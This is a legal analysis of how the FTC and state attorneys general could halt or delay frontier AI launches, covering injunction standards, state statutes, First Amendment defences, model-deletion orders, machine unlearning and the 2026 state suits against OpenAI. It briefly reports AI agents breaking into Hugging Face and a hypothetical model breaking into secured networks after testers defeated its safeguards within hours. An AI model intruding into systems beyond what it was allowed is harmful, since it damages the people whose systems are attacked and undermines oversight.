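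The Supreme Court has put the more lenient test in doubt. *Starbucks v. McKinney* (June 2024) concerned a law that lets judges grant the National Labor Relations Board any temporary relief they think "just and proper." Skadden's *NLRB Must Satisfy Traditional Preliminary Injunction Standard* (2024) explains that judges must use the four-part test unless Congress has clearly told them not to. According to SCOTUSblog, Justice Thomas found it hard to imagine how the Board could lose if it needed only a plausible legal theory. A similar objection could be made to a test that requires only serious questions about the merits.

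A commentary on JD Supra, which publishes articles by lawyers, argues that the reasoning extends to the FTC because Section 13(b) expressly requires judges to consider whether the agency is likely to succeed. The FTC can answer that Congress gave judges more specific instructions in Section 13(b) than in the labor law, and left irreparable harm out of those instructions. Both arguments seem reasonable, though the FTC's is stronger on irreparable harm than on the meaning of "likelihood."

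Within days of the *Starbucks* decision, Microsoft told the Ninth Circuit that the ruling undercut the FTC's effort to stop its purchase of Activision Blizzard, a video game company (Foretek, 2024, *Microsoft Says Starbucks Ruling Hurts FTC's Activision Case*). The judges still used their older test when they ruled in May 2025. That helps an official who sues in San Francisco, though the FTC lost the case.

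The Ninth Circuit has also been generous to the FTC in consumer protection cases. In one, according to a law firm's summary (WBK's *9th Circuit*), the judges presumed irreparable harm because the FTC was enforcing a statute, even though it had not started an administrative case.

Courts may apply the lenient test more strictly than its wording suggests. Collins (2025) wrote in *Section 13(b) Preliminary Injunction Standards for Blocking Acquisitions*, a model memo for his Georgetown law students, that no modern court has blocked a merger just because the FTC raised serious questions. Judges hold what amounts to a trial and write opinions of 60 to 170 pages on whether the FTC will probably win, partly because the companies usually abandon the merger if they lose. A judge might be just as cautious about halting an AI launch. The developer wouldn't have to abandon its model, but rivals could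 overtake it during a delay of several months.

### What judges have done in a hurry

The FTC gets its fastest results in fraud cases. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Panda Benefit Services, LLC*, the agency sued in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California on June 24, 2024, and obtained a restraining order and an asset freeze the same day. The judge held a hearing on a longer injunction two weeks later.

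The companies in such cases often don't know about the lawsuit until the judge has ruled, because the FTC asks for secrecy to keep them from hiding money or destroying records. But secrecy can make an order harder to get. In *Federal Trade Commission v. ACRO Services LLC* (2022), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee, the FTC accused ACRO of charging people to eliminate credit card debts and then doing nothing about them. Section 13(b) allows its special kind of order only "after notice to the defendant," so the judge applied the stricter four-part test. The FTC met it, and nine days after the lawsuit began the judge announced that he would grant a restraining order.

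An official suing OpenAI or Anthropic would have little reason for secrecy, since neither company is likely to disappear with its customers' money. Giving notice would take a day or two but would let the FTC argue for the easier test.

These orders also tend to be narrower than a launch ban. In *Federal Trade Commission v. GM Universeapps Ltd* (2026), a federal judge in the Northern District of California, the AI companies' home district, issued a restraining order that June against a group that sold app subscriptions. He found good cause to believe that the group had charged people without permission. The order required the group to disclose its terms, get customers' consent and make it easy to cancel, but allowed it to keep selling the apps. A developer accused of making false safety claims could ask for a similarly narrow order.

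The Microsoft case is a better guide to how long a contested request takes. The FTC asked for a preliminary injunction on June 12, 2023, and a judge temporarily blocked the purchase the next day. Another judge then held a five-day hearing and refused the injunction on July 10, four weeks after the request. The FTC had a large head start because it had been investigating for more than a year and had obtained nearly three million documents. It had also known about the deal from the beginning because of the merger-notification rules, which would not help it with an AI model.

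### State statutes that cover plans

After the *Shire* decision, Arnold & Porter's *Third Circuit Limits FTC Enforcement Toolkit* (2019) reminded companies to consider state enforcement too. State attorneys general can also sue before a violation occurs, and the most relevant state statutes are at least as broad as Section 13(b).

| State | Whom a court can stop | Practices covered |
|---|---|---|
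| California | Anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage" | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent |
| New York | Anyone who "has engaged in or is about to engage in" | Deceptive and, since early 2026, unfair or abusive |
| Massachusetts | Anyone who "is using or is about to use" | Unfair or deceptive |
| Texas | Anyone who "is engaging in, has engaged in, or is about to engage in" | False, misleading or deceptive |
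| Florida | Anyone who "has violated, is violating, or is otherwise likely to violate" | Unfair, deceptive or unconscionable |

"Proposes to engage" is probably the best wording for an official who wants to stop a launch, because it covers a plan even if the company is not about to carry it out. A published release date is plainly a proposal, and an internal schedule might be one too. Florida's "otherwise likely to violate" is also broad. Texas has the narrowest statute for this purpose, since its attorney general would generally need a misleading claim, not just a dangerous product.

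New York and Massachusetts normally require the attorney general to give a company about five days' warning before suing, and Texas requires seven. All three make exceptions when the attorney general needs urgent relief.

California also makes it easier for the government to get the order. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a county wanted to stop a company from accepting hazardous waste that, in the county's view, its permit did not allow. The California Supreme Court set out a sequence for such cases:

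1. The government shows that it is reasonably likely to win, under a law that specifically allows injunctions.
2. The judge then presumes that the possible harm to the public outweighs the possible harm to the company.
3. The company can overcome the presumption by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm.
4. If it does, the judge compares the actual harms on both sides, along with how certain the government is to win.

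The Unfair Competition Law (UCL) specifically allows injunctions, so an attorney general could use the presumption against an AI developer. But the court adopted the presumption because lawmakers had already decided the conduct was harmful. That reasoning fits dumping waste in violation of a permit better than releasing an AI model, which no California law forbids. A developer that had violated SB 53 would be in a weaker position, because the legislature has at least decided that skipping that law's precautions is wrong.

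### Uber and Lyft threaten to leave

*People v. Uber* (2020) shows how the presumption applies to a large technology company. Uber and Lyft kept treating their drivers as independent contractors after California passed a law that made it much harder for businesses to do so. The attorney general and three cities sued on May 5, 2020, partly under the UCL, and asked for a preliminary injunction. The companies replied that they could not reorganize so quickly and might have to stop offering rides in the state.

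The judge issued the injunction anyway on August 10, and in October the Court of Appeal agreed that the balance of harms favored the state. The court was not persuaded by the argument that obeying the law would be expensive, because a company that builds its business on a violation will always find it costly to stop. An AI developer could expect the same answer if it objected to losing revenue from a model it had no right to release.

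The state won in two courts, but the injunction never took effect. The Court of Appeal suspended it on August 20, just before the companies planned to shut down, and kept it suspended during the appeal. In November, California voters passed a ballot measure, funded by the companies, that exempted them from the law.

The state also had a clearer case than it would have against a new model, because the legislature had written a specific test for who counts as an employee and the judge thought Uber and Lyft obviously failed it. An official who claims a model is unreasonably dangerous has no such test to rely on.

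In California, an appeal automatically suspends an injunction that makes a company change what it is already doing, but generally doesn't suspend one that keeps things as they are. An order not to release a new model would therefore probably stay in force during an appeal, unless a higher court stepped in, which gives it an advantage over the order in Uber's case. An order to withdraw a model already in use might be suspended.

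Massachusetts has a precedent that is closer to an unfairness case against an AI developer. In 2007 its attorney general sued Fremont, a lender whose mortgages had low introductory rates. A judge found that loans combining certain features were probably unfair, even though no rule had banned the combination. The judge reasoned that Fremont should have foreseen that many borrowers would be unable to pay once the introductory rate ended unless house prices kept rising. In 2008 the state's highest court upheld a preliminary injunction that required Fremont to notify the attorney general before foreclosing. For the riskiest loans, Fremont also needed a judge's permission if the attorney general objected.

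With this preliminary injunction, the court created a small approval system under a general ban on unfair practices. But Fremont had already made the loans and borrowers were losing their homes, whereas the judge in a launch case would have to act on a prediction of harm.

### Three weeks from announcement to release

Suppose a developer announces on a Monday, day 0, that it will release a model on day 21. An official already has test results showing that the model broke into well-defended computer networks and that outside testers defeated its safeguards in a few hours. The developer's website describes the model as safe.

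The speed of earlier cases gives an idea of what is possible:

| Case | Lawsuit or request | Decision | Days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | June 24, 2024 | June 24, 2024 | 0 | Restraining order |
| ACRO | November 7, 2022 | November 16, 2022 | 9 | Restraining order, in part |
| Microsoft | June 12, 2023 | July 10, 2023 | 28 | Preliminary injunction refused |
| Uber and Lyft | May 5, 2020 | August 10, 2020 | 97 | Preliminary injunction that never took effect |

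A fast but realistic schedule might look like this:

- **Days 0 to 3.** The official asks the developer to postpone the release and to preserve its records. Meanwhile, government lawyers get sworn statements from the testers and from an outside expert who can explain the results to a judge.
- **Day 4.** The official files a lawsuit and asks for a restraining order, after telling the developer's lawyers. A state attorney general can decide to do this alone, while the FTC's commissioners have to authorize the case.
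- **Days 7 to 9.** The judge hears both sides. In a California state court, the hearing can take place the day after the developer receives notice.
- **Day 9.** The judge issues a restraining order. It binds the developer as soon as the company learns of it, and can also bind its partners, such as a cloud company that was going to offer the model.
- **Day 23.** A federal restraining order would typically expire after fourteen days, but the judge could extend it for another fourteen.
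- **Day 32.** The judge rules on a preliminary injunction, if the case moves as fast as Microsoft's.

A restraining order could therefore bind the developer on about day 9, twelve days before the release. If the judge refused one and ruled only on the preliminary injunction, the decision would come eleven days after the release.

Much depends on the restraining order, which may be easier to win than the injunction. The judge in ACRO's case noted that an order's short duration limits the harm it does. A developer would lose a few weeks of sales, but published model weights could never be recalled. A judge who had not decided whether the model was dangerous might still consider a two-week wait the safer choice. The developer might also agree to wait, since companies often prefer a short delay to arguing about whether they need to be restrained.

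The official would still have to show that the release is probably illegal, or at least that there are serious questions about its legality. The official should bring two claims, one for deception and one for unfairness. Deception is easier to prove, because the developer called the model safe and its test results suggest otherwise. Unfairness is harder to prove, but it is the claim that justifies keeping the model off the market.

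The official should also be able to say exactly what the developer must not do and when the ban would end, because appeals judges may reject a vague order, as they did in LabMD's case. "Do not give the public access to this model until the court rules on the preliminary injunction" would be clear enough for a restraining order.

### Learning about the model in time

This schedule assumes the official had the test results on the first day. Without them, three weeks is probably not enough. The FTC could send a civil investigative demand on the day of the announcement, but the developer can have up to 20 days to object, so it could object on day 20 and release the model on day 21.

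For about a year, the federal government received some of this information automatically. According to LawAI, President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law about industrial supplies, to make developers report on their most powerful models. By late January 2024, the Commerce Department had begun requiring these reports, which included safety test results but did not go to the FTC.

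The transparency report required by SB 53 could come too late, because the developer can publish it at the same time as the model. But the regular assessments of internal use that large developers send to California could reveal a dangerous model months before its release. SB 53 also protects employees who warn the attorney general about a catastrophic risk, and an employee with the test results may be an official's most likely source for them on day 0.

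An official who is already investigating a developer has a similar advantage. The FTC's 2026 investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic let it ask about models before the companies announce them. A consent order could also require a developer to notify the FTC a set number of days before each launch, which would remove most of the timing problem with that company's launches.

Public incidents don't seem to produce fast lawsuits on their own. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and California sued in November. The state needed time to investigate and choose its claims, but OpenAI released new models during those four months.

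### Would the order be a prior restraint?

A developer would almost certainly argue that an order against release violates the First Amendment. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are orders that forbid speech before it takes place. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down an order that had closed a Minneapolis newspaper as a public nuisance. A judge would therefore not uphold an order against release just because it enforces an ordinary business law. The dispute would be about whether releasing an AI model is speech.

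Old cases about encryption offer some help. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program on the internet, and the government told him he needed an export license. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled that the licensing system was a prior restraint. It reasoned that programmers use source code (the version of a program that people write and read) to explain ideas to each other, and that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a license. The full court withdrew the decision so it could rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit agreed in another encryption case, *Junger v. Daley*, that source code is protected speech, but added that the government could consider what the code does.

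The Second Circuit relied on that distinction in 2001. A hacker magazine had posted DeCSS, a short program that unlocked DVDs so that people could copy them. Film studios sued, and a judge ordered the magazine to take the program down. The appeals judges accepted that the program was speech but upheld the order because it targeted what the program did to a DVD, not any idea it expressed.

The DeCSS case also shows that a court can act quickly without stopping distribution. The studios sued on January 14, 2000, and had a preliminary injunction on January 20. By then other websites had copies, and the magazine linked to them. The judge later banned the links too, but people could still find the program. A court would face the same problem with an AI model whose weights had been published.

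Model weights are harder to describe as speech than Bernstein's program. A programmer could learn how his method worked by reading his code, but no one can learn much by reading hundreds of billions of numbers, which are mostly useful for running the model. Researchers do study weights to find out how a model works, so a developer that published them could claim to be sharing scientific information. A company that keeps its weights secret and sells access could not make that argument and would have to rely on the model's answers as speech.

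Courts have only begun to consider whether a chatbot's answers are speech. The mother of a fourteen-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot sued the company, which asked a federal judge in Florida to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. In May 2025 the judge said she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. But she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive information. The parties settled in early 2026.

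In a 2024 case about social media, Justice Barrett raised a related doubt about whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves content decisions to an AI system and no person makes the judgments. This doubt matters less if the rights at stake belong to users. Millions of people use chatbots to read and write about politics, science and religion, and it would be odd if the government could cut them off without raising any First Amendment question.

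An official's best reply is to focus on what the model does, such as breaking into computers. If the order targets that ability, a judge might treat it as the Second Circuit treated the DeCSS order, and ask whether it serves an important purpose without burdening much more speech than necessary. An order against a model for being too persuasive, or for giving the wrong answers about politics, would be much harder to defend.

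Even then, a ban on the whole model might be too broad. If the danger is cyberattacks, the developer could offer to release a version that refuses to help with them, or to limit the full version to security researchers. The judge would want the party seeking the ban to explain why that was not enough. Evidence that testers had defeated the refusals within hours would be a good answer to the first offer.

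A 1979 case suggests that a judge might accept a prior restraint if the possible harm were severe enough. The magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, and a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped it. The judge reasoned that wrongly allowing the article could contribute to a nuclear war, while wrongly blocking it would only delay publication. This resembles the argument for blocking a model over a small chance of catastrophe. But the government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which specifically restricts information about nuclear weapons, and Section 5 contains nothing similar about AI. The government dropped its case about six months later, after others had published much of the same information.

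In 1968 the Supreme Court struck down a ten-day order against a political rally because officials had obtained it without trying to tell the organizers. If releasing a model might count as speech, a secret restraining order like the one in Panda's case could be struck down for the same reason. An order issued after even a short hearing would have a better chance of surviving.

A developer may raise the First Amendment before anyone sues over a launch. The FTC sent a civil investigative demand to Media Matters, a group that had reported on hateful posts on Elon Musk's platform X. As the D.C. Circuit (2025) recounts, Media Matters claimed the FTC was retaliating for its reporting, and a district judge blocked the demand. An AI company that had criticized the government could make a similar claim. It would need evidence of retaliation, but the dispute could easily take longer than three weeks.

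### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, prevents courts from treating an internet company as the publisher of information that someone else provided. As a result, people usually cannot sue a social media company over another user's post.

A Section 230 defense would probably be weaker than the First Amendment one. A chatbot composes its own answers, even though it learned from other people's writing, so the developer is at least partly responsible for creating them. In 2009 the Tenth Circuit refused to protect Accusearch, a website that sold people's private telephone records, because the company had helped develop the illegal content by paying researchers to obtain it. A lawsuit about an agent that attacks computers would be even further from the law's purpose, since it would not depend on anything the developer had published.

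## Orders to delete a model

An injunction can keep a model off the market while a case is pending, but the developer still has the model. Algorithmic disgorgement, also called model deletion, requires a company to destroy a model that it built with unlawfully obtained data or through other unlawful conduct. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Lee, 2025) counts at least ten such FTC orders since 2019, nearly all of them in settlements. None of these orders involved a frontier model.

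For someone who wants to block a launch, the remedy is attractive because the FTC would not have to predict what the model will do after release. A company that trains a model on data it had no right to use has already broken the law when training ends.

The FTC first used the remedy against Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that gathered data through a Facebook app. The app told users it would not collect identifiable information, then collected their Facebook user IDs. Between 250,000 and 270,000 people used the app, and through them the firm obtained information about another 50 to 65 million users, according to Byte Back's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica for Deceiving Facebook Users* (2019).

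The FTC's *Final Order* of November 2019 required Cambridge Analytica to destroy the data and any work product that came from it even in part, "including any algorithms or equations," within ten days of the order taking effect. But the company had shut down the year before and did not contest the case, so nobody argued that the FTC lacked the power to order this.

### Everalbum

Everalbum was still in business when the FTC investigated it. Its app, Ever, stored people's photos and videos, and in 2017 the company added a feature that used face recognition to group photos by the people in them. The Federal Register's *Everalbum, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2021) describes four times the company used images from customers' photos to develop face-recognition technology. One of those times, it used the results to build services it sold to other businesses under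 the name Paravision.

The FTC alleged that Everalbum deceived users in two ways. In July 2018 the company published a help article implying that face recognition was off unless a user turned it on. In most places it was on by default, and users there could not turn it off until April 2019. Everalbum also told users it would delete their photos and videos if they deactivated their accounts, but it kept them indefinitely.

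Everalbum settled without admitting the allegations. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required the company to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users, including pictures of their faces. Everalbum had ninety days to delete them and confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

The order let Everalbum keep the numerical descriptions of a customer's face if that customer expressly consented, but the company had to delete any model it had trained on the customer's photos, even with consent. It could still train a new face recognition model on customers' photos after explaining its purposes and getting their express permission.

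Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, welcomed the order because it made Everalbum "forfeit the fruits of its deception." He contrasted it with earlier settlements that let Google and Facebook keep technology they had improved with unlawfully obtained data. He also regretted that Everalbum paid no penalty. Without one, losing the models was probably the company's largest loss under the settlement.

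Chopra also called face recognition "fundamentally flawed" and supported moratoria on it. Until legislators acted, he wanted the FTC to use existing law to take the technology away from companies that had built it with unlawfully collected faces. An official worried about frontier AI could similarly use a data violation to stop a model that seems dangerous for other reasons.

The order may not have hurt Everalbum's business much. The company closed Ever in August 2020 and said that Paravision's next model, released that September, "does not use any Ever users' data," according to Biometric Update's *FTC declares facial recognition surveillance tech dangerous, warns against federal privacy pre-emption*. Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision* reports that when the FTC made the order final in 2021, the company said it had already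 deleted the old data and algorithms. If so, Paravision had replaced the models before the FTC could make it delete them. A frontier developer expecting a deletion order could try to do the same.

### Rite Aid

The FTC's case against Rite Aid, a drugstore chain, concerned how the company used an AI system, not how its training data was obtained. Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. Its watchlist contained tens of thousands of images, many of them blurry. When the system found a supposed match, it sent an alert to an employee's phone. Employees were usually instructed to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused.

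The system made thousands of false matches. In one five-day period, it reported the same person more than 900 times, in over 130 Rite Aid stores from New York to Seattle. Employees followed customers, searched them and accused them of theft in front of their families. CBS News reported that one employee searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match, and that her mother said she had missed work because the girl was so upset. The system also matched a Black woman with an image that Rite Aid had labeled as "a white lady with blonde hair."

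The FTC alleged that Rite Aid acted unfairly by failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm from false matches, not that face recognition is always unfair. According to the FTC, Rite Aid never asked its first supplier whether anyone had tested the system, even though the supplier expressly refused to vouch for its accuracy. Rite Aid also ignored its own standards for image quality, gave employees little training on false matches and did not track them. The FTC applied the same theory it uses in data-security cases, treating inadequate testing as it treats inadequate encryption.

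In December 2023, Rite Aid agreed not to use face recognition for security or surveillance for five years. It also had to delete the images it had collected and any models or algorithms derived from them, and direct third parties that had received the images to do the same. Before deploying any automated biometric security system in the future, it would need proof that the system was accurate, and it would have to shut the system down if it had reason to believe that errors were putting consumers at risk.

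Rite Aid's five-year ban is probably the closest the FTC has come to barring the deployment of an AI system because it was dangerous. The testing requirement also resembles the one LawAI would like the FTC to impose on frontier developers. But Rite Aid had used the system for eight years and stopped in 2020 before the FTC acted, and by then the FTC could point to many injured customers. The company was also in bankruptcy and already under a 2010 data-security order, which the FTC accused it of violating. A leading AI developer would probably resist a five-year ban much harder.

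The order also restricted only Rite Aid, so the companies that supplied its face recognition technology could keep selling it to others. Lee points out that the deletion clause covered models built from Rite Aid's images, which might not include the model that made the false matches. A similar order against a bank that misused a chatbot would not stop the chatbot's developer from releasing it to everyone else.

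### Later orders, and a change of policy

Lee lists several other settlements in which companies agreed to delete models or algorithms:

| Company | Year | What the FTC objected to |
|---|---|---|
| WW, formerly Weight Watchers | 2022 | Its weight-management service for children collected their data without proper notice to parents or verifiable consent |
| Edmodo | 2023 | Its education platform used children's data without parental consent |
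| Ring | 2023 | Hundreds of employees and contractors could watch videos from customers' homes |
| X-Mode | 2024 | Its handling of people's location data |
| Avast | 2024 | Its sale of people's browsing records |
| Cerebral | 2024 | Its disclosure of patients' data |

The FTC has been less interested in ordering deletion under its current leadership. In March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said that such orders "are viewed as the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). He said all options were still available, but that a remedy "needs to actually solve the problem." The FTC's $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy did not require deletion.

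On the day Meador spoke, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid. In 2014 the founder of Clarifai, a face-recognition company, had emailed an OkCupid founder to say that the site "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data." OkCupid violated its own privacy policy by giving Clarifai nearly three million users' photos, along with demographic and location data. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) forbids OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas from misrepresenting how they handle personal information, but it does not require anyone to delete anything.

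Clarifai deleted the photos anyway and certified the deletion to the FTC on April 7. It later told a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. Clarifai didn't say how long it had used the models. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether versions survive elsewhere.

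OkCupid broke its promise, but Clarifai had the models. A frontier developer that buys data from another company could be in Clarifai's position. The FTC would then have to show that the developer itself acted unfairly or deceptively, perhaps by buying data it knew the seller had no right to share.

The FTC's current officials may also be less willing to find a violation. Christopher Mufarrige, who runs its consumer protection bureau, argued in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* (2026) that people often choose products for their price or function, so claims about privacy may be less likely to be material. He did not say that privacy claims never matter. But a broken privacy promise that is not material is not deceptive, so the FTC has no basis for ordering a company to delete a model that resulted from it.

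### When only a little of the data is unlawful

A face-recognition company may depend heavily on one collection of photos, but a frontier model learns from an enormous mixture of sources, and the unlawful part could be tiny. For example, if a developer trains a model on 20 trillion words, including 2 billion from private conversations that it had promised not to use, those conversations make up 0.01 percent of the total.

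If an order used the wording of the Everalbum order, the developer would have to delete the whole model, because it built the model "in part" with the conversations. The wording sets no minimum share of the training data and makes no exception for data that had no noticeable effect on the finished model.

Ordinary disgorgement takes more account of where the profit came from than an order to delete a model does. Lee gives the example of an embezzler who steals $100,000 and buys property that rises in value to $150,000. The employer may be able to claim the full $150,000, because the property was bought entirely with stolen money. If the embezzler had added $900,000 of legitimate money and bought a building now worth $1.5 million, the employer's proportionate share would still be $150,000, and few people would think the building should be demolished.

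Nobody can neatly cut 0.01 percent out of a model. The share of the training text is also a poor measure of what the developer gained from it. Two billion words of conversations between doctors and patients might contribute little to a chatbot's general performance but a great deal to its medical advice. A judge would want to know how the model would have performed without those conversations, and the best way to find out is to train another model without them.

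Criminal courts face a similar problem with evidence from illegal searches. They generally exclude it, along with other evidence it led to, but prosecutors can use evidence they would inevitably have found without the search. A developer could argue by analogy that it would have built nearly the same model without the conversations. That is a good argument against destroying the model, though a judge might still punish the broken promise in another way.

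### Fine-tuned models, distilled models and customers

Developers usually fine-tune a model, which means training it further for a particular purpose. The fine-tuned version starts with everything the original learned, so it would clearly fall under a clause about models developed "in part" with the unlawful data.

Deletion orders apply less clearly to distillation, in which a developer trains a model, often a smaller and cheaper one, on another model's answers. The new model may never process the original data, but it still benefits from what the first model learned. Everalbum's order covered models developed "using" the biometric information, and a developer could argue that a distilled model did not use it. Cambridge Analytica's order covered anything that "originated, in whole or in part," from the data, which fits distillation better.

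The broader wording could cover many later models. If a model trained on unlawful data wrote practice problems for its successor, the successor might have originated partly from that data. After a few generations, one broken promise could affect every model the company sells. An official who wanted to include descendants would need to specify how close the connection has to be, or the order could be too vague to enforce.

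An order would also affect customers who had done nothing wrong. A hospital that had spent a year adapting its software to the model would have to switch to another. If the developer had published the weights, anyone who had downloaded them could keep their copies because the order would not bind them. Rite Aid had to tell third parties to delete material derived from its images, but Lee says it is unclear what would happen if they refused, since they had not agreed to the settlement.

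### Removing the data's influence

Machine unlearning, which removes the unlawful data's influence and keeps the rest of the model, would be much less wasteful than deleting the whole model. The most reliable method is to retrain the model without the data, which for a frontier model could mean repeating months of expensive work.

Bourtoule and colleagues, in *Machine Unlearning* (2021), proposed a way to prepare for having to remove data. A developer divides its data into separate parts, trains a model on each part and combines the models' answers. If some data must be removed, the developer retrains only the model that learned from it. This works well for some kinds of software, but it does not help a developer that has already trained one large model on all its data.

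Other methods change the finished model. For example, the developer might train it to do worse on the text it should forget while trying to preserve its performance on everything else. Shi and colleagues tested eight methods in *MUSE* (2024), using news articles and the Harry Potter books. Most of the methods made the models less able to repeat the text or answer questions about it. But in all but one case, an outsider could still find strong signs of which text had been in the training data, and the methods often made the models generally less useful.

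Unlearned information can also come back, apparently because some methods hide much of it without erasing it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2025) tested the effect of compressing models after unlearning, which companies often do to make them cheaper to run. With unlearning methods designed to keep the model useful, models retained an average of 21 percent of the targeted knowledge before compression and 83 percent after. Deeb and Roger (2024) found that retraining models on some of the unlearned facts restored 88 percent of the original accuracy on the others.

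Newer methods may do better, and hiding information is sometimes enough. If the FTC is concerned that a chatbot might repeat someone's private messages, reliably blocking it from doing so would solve most of the problem. But the block would not remove any unfair advantage the developer gained from the messages.

Unlearning is therefore a plausible substitute for deletion in a privacy settlement, especially when only a small share of the training data is unlawful. The FTC would have to test the result, including after compression and further training, rather than accept the developer's word. But even perfect unlearning would let the developer keep the model, so it would not help an official whose real aim was to stop a launch.

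### Does the FTC have the authority?

No court has decided whether the FTC can force an unwilling company to delete a model, and Lee notes that some commentators doubt the agency could win a contested order. In 2022 the FTC said it was considering writing the remedy into a regulation.

Calling model deletion "disgorgement" doesn't help the FTC's case. Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created From Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021) recounts that in early 2021 Rebecca Slaughter, then the acting chair, compared deleting Everalbum's models to making a company give up money it had earned through deception. That April, the Supreme Court's AMG decision ended the FTC's power to recover money under Section 13(b), so in federal court the agency would now do better to describe deletion as a way to prevent future harm, such as the continued use of people's faces without permission.

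The FTC may have a stronger position in its own administrative cases. In the 1946 dispute over the name "Alpacuna," the Supreme Court gave the FTC a wide choice of remedies as long as they were reasonably related to the violation. Deleting a face-recognition model trained on improperly used photos probably meets that standard. Deleting a general-purpose model because 0.01 percent of its data was improperly used might not, particularly since the Court also told the FTC to consider whether a milder remedy would work.

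States could seek deletion under their own laws. When Texas sued Meta in 2022 for using face recognition on people's photos without their consent, it asked the court to order the destruction of any neural network trained on the data. The case settled without such an order. In January 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator did order Alipay to destroy a model that estimated whether people would have enough money in their accounts, because Alipay had built it with data that other companies transferred without proper consent.

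### Is it too harsh?

Law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend argues in *The Deletion Remedy* that deletion can be a grossly disproportionate penalty, because orders are usually worded without regard to how much the unlawful data contributed to the model. He wants judges to consider how blameworthy the company was, how much hardship deletion would cause and whether a narrower remedy was available. Lee adds that deletion can leave the company responsible untouched while hurting others that use the model. Rite Aid, for example, might have had no models of its own to delete.

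These are good objections, but a rule that spared every model with only a small share of unlawful data would favor the largest companies. A startup that trained on a million stolen photos would lose its model, while a frontier developer could mix the same photos with billions of others and keep its own. Without deletion, the developer might pay no penalty for a first violation, so it would have little reason to be careful, especially if customers never found out.

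A judge or the FTC could choose something in between. They could let the developer keep the model for existing customers but require it to leave the data out of the next one, or give it six months to train a replacement before deleting the original. Either would take away some of the benefit of breaking the law without immediately cutting off the hospital.

Deletion is easiest to justify before a release. No hospital depends on the model yet, nobody has published the weights, and most of the loss falls on the company that misused the data. A developer might reasonably object to losing a model that cost a billion dollars to train, but it could not argue that the order would take a service away from millions of people.

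### Deletion as a way to block a launch

Suppose a developer secretly trains its next model on conversations it had promised to keep private, and an employee tells the FTC a month before release. The developer has already broken its promise, so the FTC could bring a deception case and ask for deletion of the model at the end of the case.

The FTC would still need a court to stop the release in the meantime. A judge would be reluctant to order deletion before deciding the case, because deletion can't be undone, but might order the developer not to release or use the model until then. The FTC could struggle to get even that order under Section 13(b), which requires a violation that is happening or about to happen. After *Shire*, a developer could argue that the violation ended when training did. The FTC would have to argue that the misuse continues whenever the company uses the model, or that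 release would expose the private conversations to new people.

Investigations have also been much slower than product launches. OkCupid shared its photos in 2014, the FTC opened its investigation after a newspaper article in 2019, and the settlement came in 2026. Frontier developers often replace their models within months. Without an informant or an investigation already under way, a deletion order would probably come after the model had been released and replaced.

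The larger limitation is that whether a developer used data unlawfully has little to do with whether its model is dangerous. The FTC would have a basis for deleting a harmless chatbot that learned from children's messages its developer had no right to use. If a model that can break into well-defended computer networks learned only from licensed books and public software, its training data would give the FTC no basis for deleting it.

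Some advocates want courts to order deletion because of what a model does, regardless of its training data. The mother who sued Character.AI over her son's death asked for this, among other remedies, before the case settled. Lee calls it "use-based" deletion and compares it to a product recall. But a recall normally follows evidence that a product is harming people. For an unreleased model built with lawful data, an official would first have to prove that the release would be unlawful, which is difficult because it requires showing that harm is "likely." If the official succeeded, the developer could still retrain the model on the same data unless the order also prohibited that.

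## The 2026 state lawsuits against OpenAI

Ten states sued OpenAI between June and November 2026, each under its own laws and in its own courts. Most of their allegations concern ChatGPT, which was already on sale. But Florida, Arkansas and California also want judges to control how OpenAI develops or tests models it has not released, so their suits could show whether consumer protection law works before a launch. No court has yet decided in any of the ten states' suits whether OpenAI broke the law.

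| State | Filed | Main legal claims | Limits it seeks on unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | June 1 | Unfair and deceptive practices, negligence, product liability, public nuisance | None in the complaint, but a September motion asks the judge to stop development of new models without independent guardrails |
| Arkansas, on the same day as seven other states | October 14 | Deceptive practices, children's privacy | No testing of the most advanced models until outside monitors approve the safeguards, and no self-improving models until OpenAI shows they are safe |
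| California | November 16 | Unfair Competition Law (UCL), public nuisance | Changes to how OpenAI tests and monitors its models |

### Letters before lawsuits

In December 2025, before the 2026 lawsuits, a bipartisan group of 42 attorneys general urged more than a dozen technology companies to adopt stronger safeguards against chatbots that flatter users or encourage their delusions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). They also asked the companies to test models for these problems, and to let outside researchers evaluate the models, before releasing them to the public.

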